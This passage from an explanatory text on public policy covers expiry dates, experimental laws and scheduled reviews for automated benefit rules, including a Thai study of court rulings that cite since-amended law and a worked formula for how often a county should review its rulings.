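Congress has never adopted a general schedule of reviews, although the Senate passed one by 87 votes to 1 in 1978. Congress does put expiry dates on individual laws, with varied results. Gersen notes that it let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse, but renewed most of the expiring parts of the Patriot Act, an anti-terrorism law. It renewed the law on independent counsels several times before letting it expire. Since the late 1970s it has extended one group of tax provisions so regularly that people call them "extenders".

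Gersen argues that expiry dates are most useful when the first judgement is likely to be wrong, for instance just after a shock, because lawmakers can return to the question later with more information and think about it more calmly. If the first judgement is probably right, a permanent law is better. Kysar (2011) replies that sunset provisions don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Who is right depends partly on whether anyone collects new evidence before the law expires, because the deadline itself only creates an occasion to use it.

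Experimental legislation deals with that problem by planning the evaluation from the start. An experimental law is temporary, applies only to some places or people, and ends with an assessment of how it worked. The Netherlands and France used such laws in the 1970s to introduce controversial policies. Ranchordás (2021) recommends borrowing methods from social science field experiments to make their design more transparent and objective. The county could apply its loan rule to a random half of new claims and compare how many people in each group fall behind on rent, although claimants in identical circumstances would get different decisions during the trial.

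Wiemers, reviewing an earlier book by Ranchordás in *Evidenzbasierte Gesetzgebung*, observes that Western democracies hardly use expiry dates and scheduled reviews systematically. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, found a substantial lack of evidence on how expiry and review clauses work, even though Germany treats expiry clauses as a key tool for cutting regulation. *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2018) also criticizes the lack of evidence on temporary laws in general.

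### Old rulings and changed laws

A stored ruling can go out of date when lawmakers change the law it relied on. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) measured how often this happens in Thailand. For each law cited in 156,650 court decisions, it compared the text on the day of the decision with the text on September 1, 2026.

| Court | Records begin | Decisions citing law that has since changed |
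|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 1935 | 67.1% |
| Constitutional Court | 1998 | 62.4% |
| Administrative Courts | 2001 | 42.6% |
| Court of Appeal for Specialised Cases | 2016 | 23.3% |
| All four | | 50.7% |

The differences between courts partly reflect the age of their records, although half of the cases from the 2010s cited a section that lawmakers rewrote within five years.

In one case, a woman died without a spouse, children or living parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the law did not list siblings among the heirs. Lawmakers added them in 2015, so a program that still followed the 2014 ruling would refuse money to siblings who are now entitled to it.

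These percentages count every decision that relied on at least one section whose text has since been amended. They don't mean that two thirds of Supreme Court decisions are wrong, because the courts applied the law of their day. Many amendments also leave the rule as it was. Of the 759 cases in the researchers' test set that relied on amended law, the amendment changed the rule in 428 and only the wording in 331. In one of the wording changes, a section on divorce that used to divide property between "the man" and the woman now divides it between the spouses.

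Thai lawyers may know about these changes, but a program that searches for similar cases won't take them into account unless someone records them, and the people who build such tools often fail to do so. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 sets of legal questions for testing AI and found that only nine fully recorded which version of a law the answers relied on, and none graded a model on this. In their own earlier set, 2.3% of the citations had gone out of date within two years.

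If a case library records which version of the rule each ruling relied on, then when the rule changes, the office can list every case decided under the old text. A reviewer also needs the old text to judge whether Ana's ruling was right at the time, and the current text to decide whether it should guide new claims. When the researchers gave 13 open-weight models the current text to answer questions about old cases, the models' scores fell by 0.25 points out of 10 if lawmakers had amended the law and by 0.79 if they had repealed it.

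Version numbers won't catch every ruling that needs review. The county might never amend the phrase "regular payments from other people", in which case Ana's ruling would stay in the library with a current citation.

### Four ways to start a review

None of the sunset studies tested blind re-decision or reviews after a change of model. The support for both comes from reasoning and from the experiments and histories in earlier sections.

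| What starts the review | Catches | Misses | Becomes a formality when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed expiry date | Rules nobody complains about, including mistakes in claimants' favour | Harm done before the date | Officials renew a long list in one vote |
| Successful appeals | Mistaken refusals that people contest | Mistaken approvals, and losses too small to contest | Staff correct each case as an "exception" and never count them together |
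| Random re-decision by someone blind to the first result | Doubtful rulings in both directions | Rare kinds of case, and assumptions both deciders share | The reviewer can see or guess the first answer |
| A change of model or supplier | Answers that depended on the old model | Mistakes that both models copy from the manual or library | Staff check only that the new answers match the old ones |

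An expiry date does little if it removes only the sentence in the manual. *After the sunset*, an article on temporary laws, argues that a law can keep affecting behaviour after it expires. The county's expiry date also has to cover the forty-one stored rulings and the condition in the code. The county could make renewal a real decision by requiring an official to decide several current claims without the rule before signing.

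Appeals, which trigger Meta's circuit breaker, give faster warning. But whoever starts a review influences what gets reviewed. Colorado lets people request cost-benefit analyses of regulations, and the Mercatus Center's *Colorado's Expiring Benefit-Cost Analysis Requirements for Regulations* points out that requests tend to come from groups with a particular stake. In a 2012 survey, most responding agencies said that such an analysis rarely, if ever, changed a rule. A successful appeal is stronger evidence of a problem than a request is, because someone has already found a mistake.

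Random re-decision is the only one of the four that can estimate how many rulings are doubtful. If family loans make up 1% of rulings, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of including none, so the county should draw some cases from each category. If different officials re-decide ten family-loan cases and reverse all ten, the rule is probably wrong. If they reverse about five, the question is open, and the county should choose an answer deliberately.

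The reviewers need the law and the original facts, but they must not see the county's own rule about loans, because it reveals the first decision. Shared rules probably misled Michigan's fraud investigators in the same way. A model can do some of this work more cheaply, as in the experiment on re-deciding stored cases, but it may tend to decide cases the same way the first model did.

Before changing models, the county could run a set of borderline claims through both the old and new versions several times, with and without the case library. The runs without the library would help show whether the versions agree only because they copy it. Running the same set every month would also help catch changes a supplier makes without renaming the model.

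### How often to review

State sunset laws usually set intervals of four to twelve years. Colorado lengthened its cycle from six years to ten in 1981 as part of an effort to cut costs. An office can instead work out an interval from the cost of a review and the harm it prevents.

Let c be the cost of a review, r the chance that a sound ruling goes wrong in any month, and h the monthly cost of a wrong one. If the office reviews the ruling every T months, it spends c/T a month on reviews. The ruling goes wrong about rT times per interval and, on average, stays wrong for half the interval, T/2. That adds h × rT × T/2 per interval, or rhT/2 a month. The total monthly cost is

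c/T + rhT/2.

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2c/(rh)).

With c = 30, r = 0.01 and h = 15, the cheapest interval is √(60/0.15) = 20 months.

| Months between reviews | Cost of reviews a month | Cost of wrong rulings a month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.00 | 0.38 | 6.38 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
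| 20 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 3.75 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 5.00 |

The interval doesn't need to be exact, since one half or twice as long as the best raises the total by only a quarter. The formula is approximate because it ignores the fact that a ruling that has already gone wrong can't go wrong again before the next review. Allowing for that gives a best interval of about 21.5 months.

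The monthly rate is the hardest number to estimate. In Thailand, half of the cases from the 2010s cited a section that changed within five years, or about 1.2% a month. If a little over half of such changes affect the rule, as in the researchers' test set, the rate is closer to 0.6%. An office could estimate its own rate by repeatedly re-deciding cases blind.

Frequent review is more worthwhile when a ruling has been copied to other cases. If a review costs $3,000, the rate is 1% a month, and a wrong ruling costs each claimant $200 a month, the best interval between reviews for Ana alone would be about 55 months. If one review settles the question for all forty-one people, the best interval would be less than nine months.

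The formula assumes that the ruling was right at the last review, that it is equally likely to go wrong in any month, and that a review always finds and stops the error. It also leaves out the cost of repairing past decisions. The first assumption fits Ana's case poorly. If there is a 40% chance that her ruling was wrong from the first day, the expected harm is 0.4 × 15 = 6 a month, and a review that costs 30 recovers its cost in five months. The county should check a doubtful ruling before anyone copies it, and use the formula only to schedule later reviews. Where either answer is lawful and reasonable, the county must also decide what counts as "wrong".

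A trigger does better than a schedule if it is quick and reliable. If it fires an average of d months after a ruling goes wrong and never gives a false alarm, the monthly cost is 0.01 × (30 + 15d), which is below the schedule's 3 as long as d is less than 18. The county handles about forty family loans a year. If one in ten claimants appeals and half of them win, the first successful appeal arrives after six months on average, and reviewing the rule at that point costs 1.2 a month. If the county waits for three successes, the average delay is 18 months and the advantage disappears. A trigger with a six-month delay also loses its advantage if it causes one unnecessary review a year, because that adds 2.5 a month.

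Appeals also miss some errors. If appeals catch half of the errors promptly, the county still needs scheduled reviews to find the rest, but it can hold those reviews about 28 months apart.

### Mass renewal, lobbying and gaps in service

A review scheme can go badly wrong if it takes on too much, as Alabama's did. In 1977, the state's House of Representatives voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours, less than a minute each. A county with 600 coded rules and a 20-month cycle would need to review 30 rules a month. At a day per rule, the work would take one and a half full-time officials.

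If the county can't spare them, it should review the less harmful rules less often instead of hurrying through every review. By the formula, a rule that does a quarter of the harm needs review half as often. Tennessee did something similar when it allotted 6,000 hours to its mental health department and fewer than 50 to four farming boards. Hurried reviews save less than they seem to because they have to be done more often. In the earlier example, if each review found only half the wrong rulings, the best interval would fall from 20 months to about 11.5, and the total cost would rise from 3 to 5.2 a month.

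Lobbyists also know when to turn up if a rule has an expiry date. In the Common Cause survey, pressure from professional associations was the main reason legislators voted against the reviewers' recommendations. A third of respondents said they heard only from licensed professionals. *Agency Heads' Assessments of Sunset Review in Texas, USA* (1997) suggests that agencies with more influence and support resist change more easily. The software supplier and the housing office would probably attend the county's review, but Ana probably wouldn't. Random re-decision is harder to lobby because nobody knows in advance which files an official will draw. Another safeguard is to give the review to someone who isn't responsible for the rule. *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes that inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, periodically examine major regulations,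 starting with a pilot study.

The Archbridge Institute recommends avoiding automatic extensions, because officials have no reason to review a rule that will be extended anyway. But if they miss the deadline for a benefits program, letting it expire could leave thousands of people without money. The county can avoid both problems by specifying what replaces an expired rule. When the rule on family loans lapses, for example, an official could decide those claims by hand. There are about forty a year, which is manageable, and the extra work gives the office a reason to settle the question. Ending the whole program on one date would be far more dangerous, because the office might not have enough staff to do its work by hand.

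The remaining objection is that people can't plan around rules that may disappear. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that every law should expire after 19 years, and James Madison answered that this would bring instability and factional struggle. Changing an automated rule can be less disruptive than changing a constitution. The county can stop counting loans as income immediately, since few claimants will object to receiving more, and if it decides to start counting them, it can begin with new claims.
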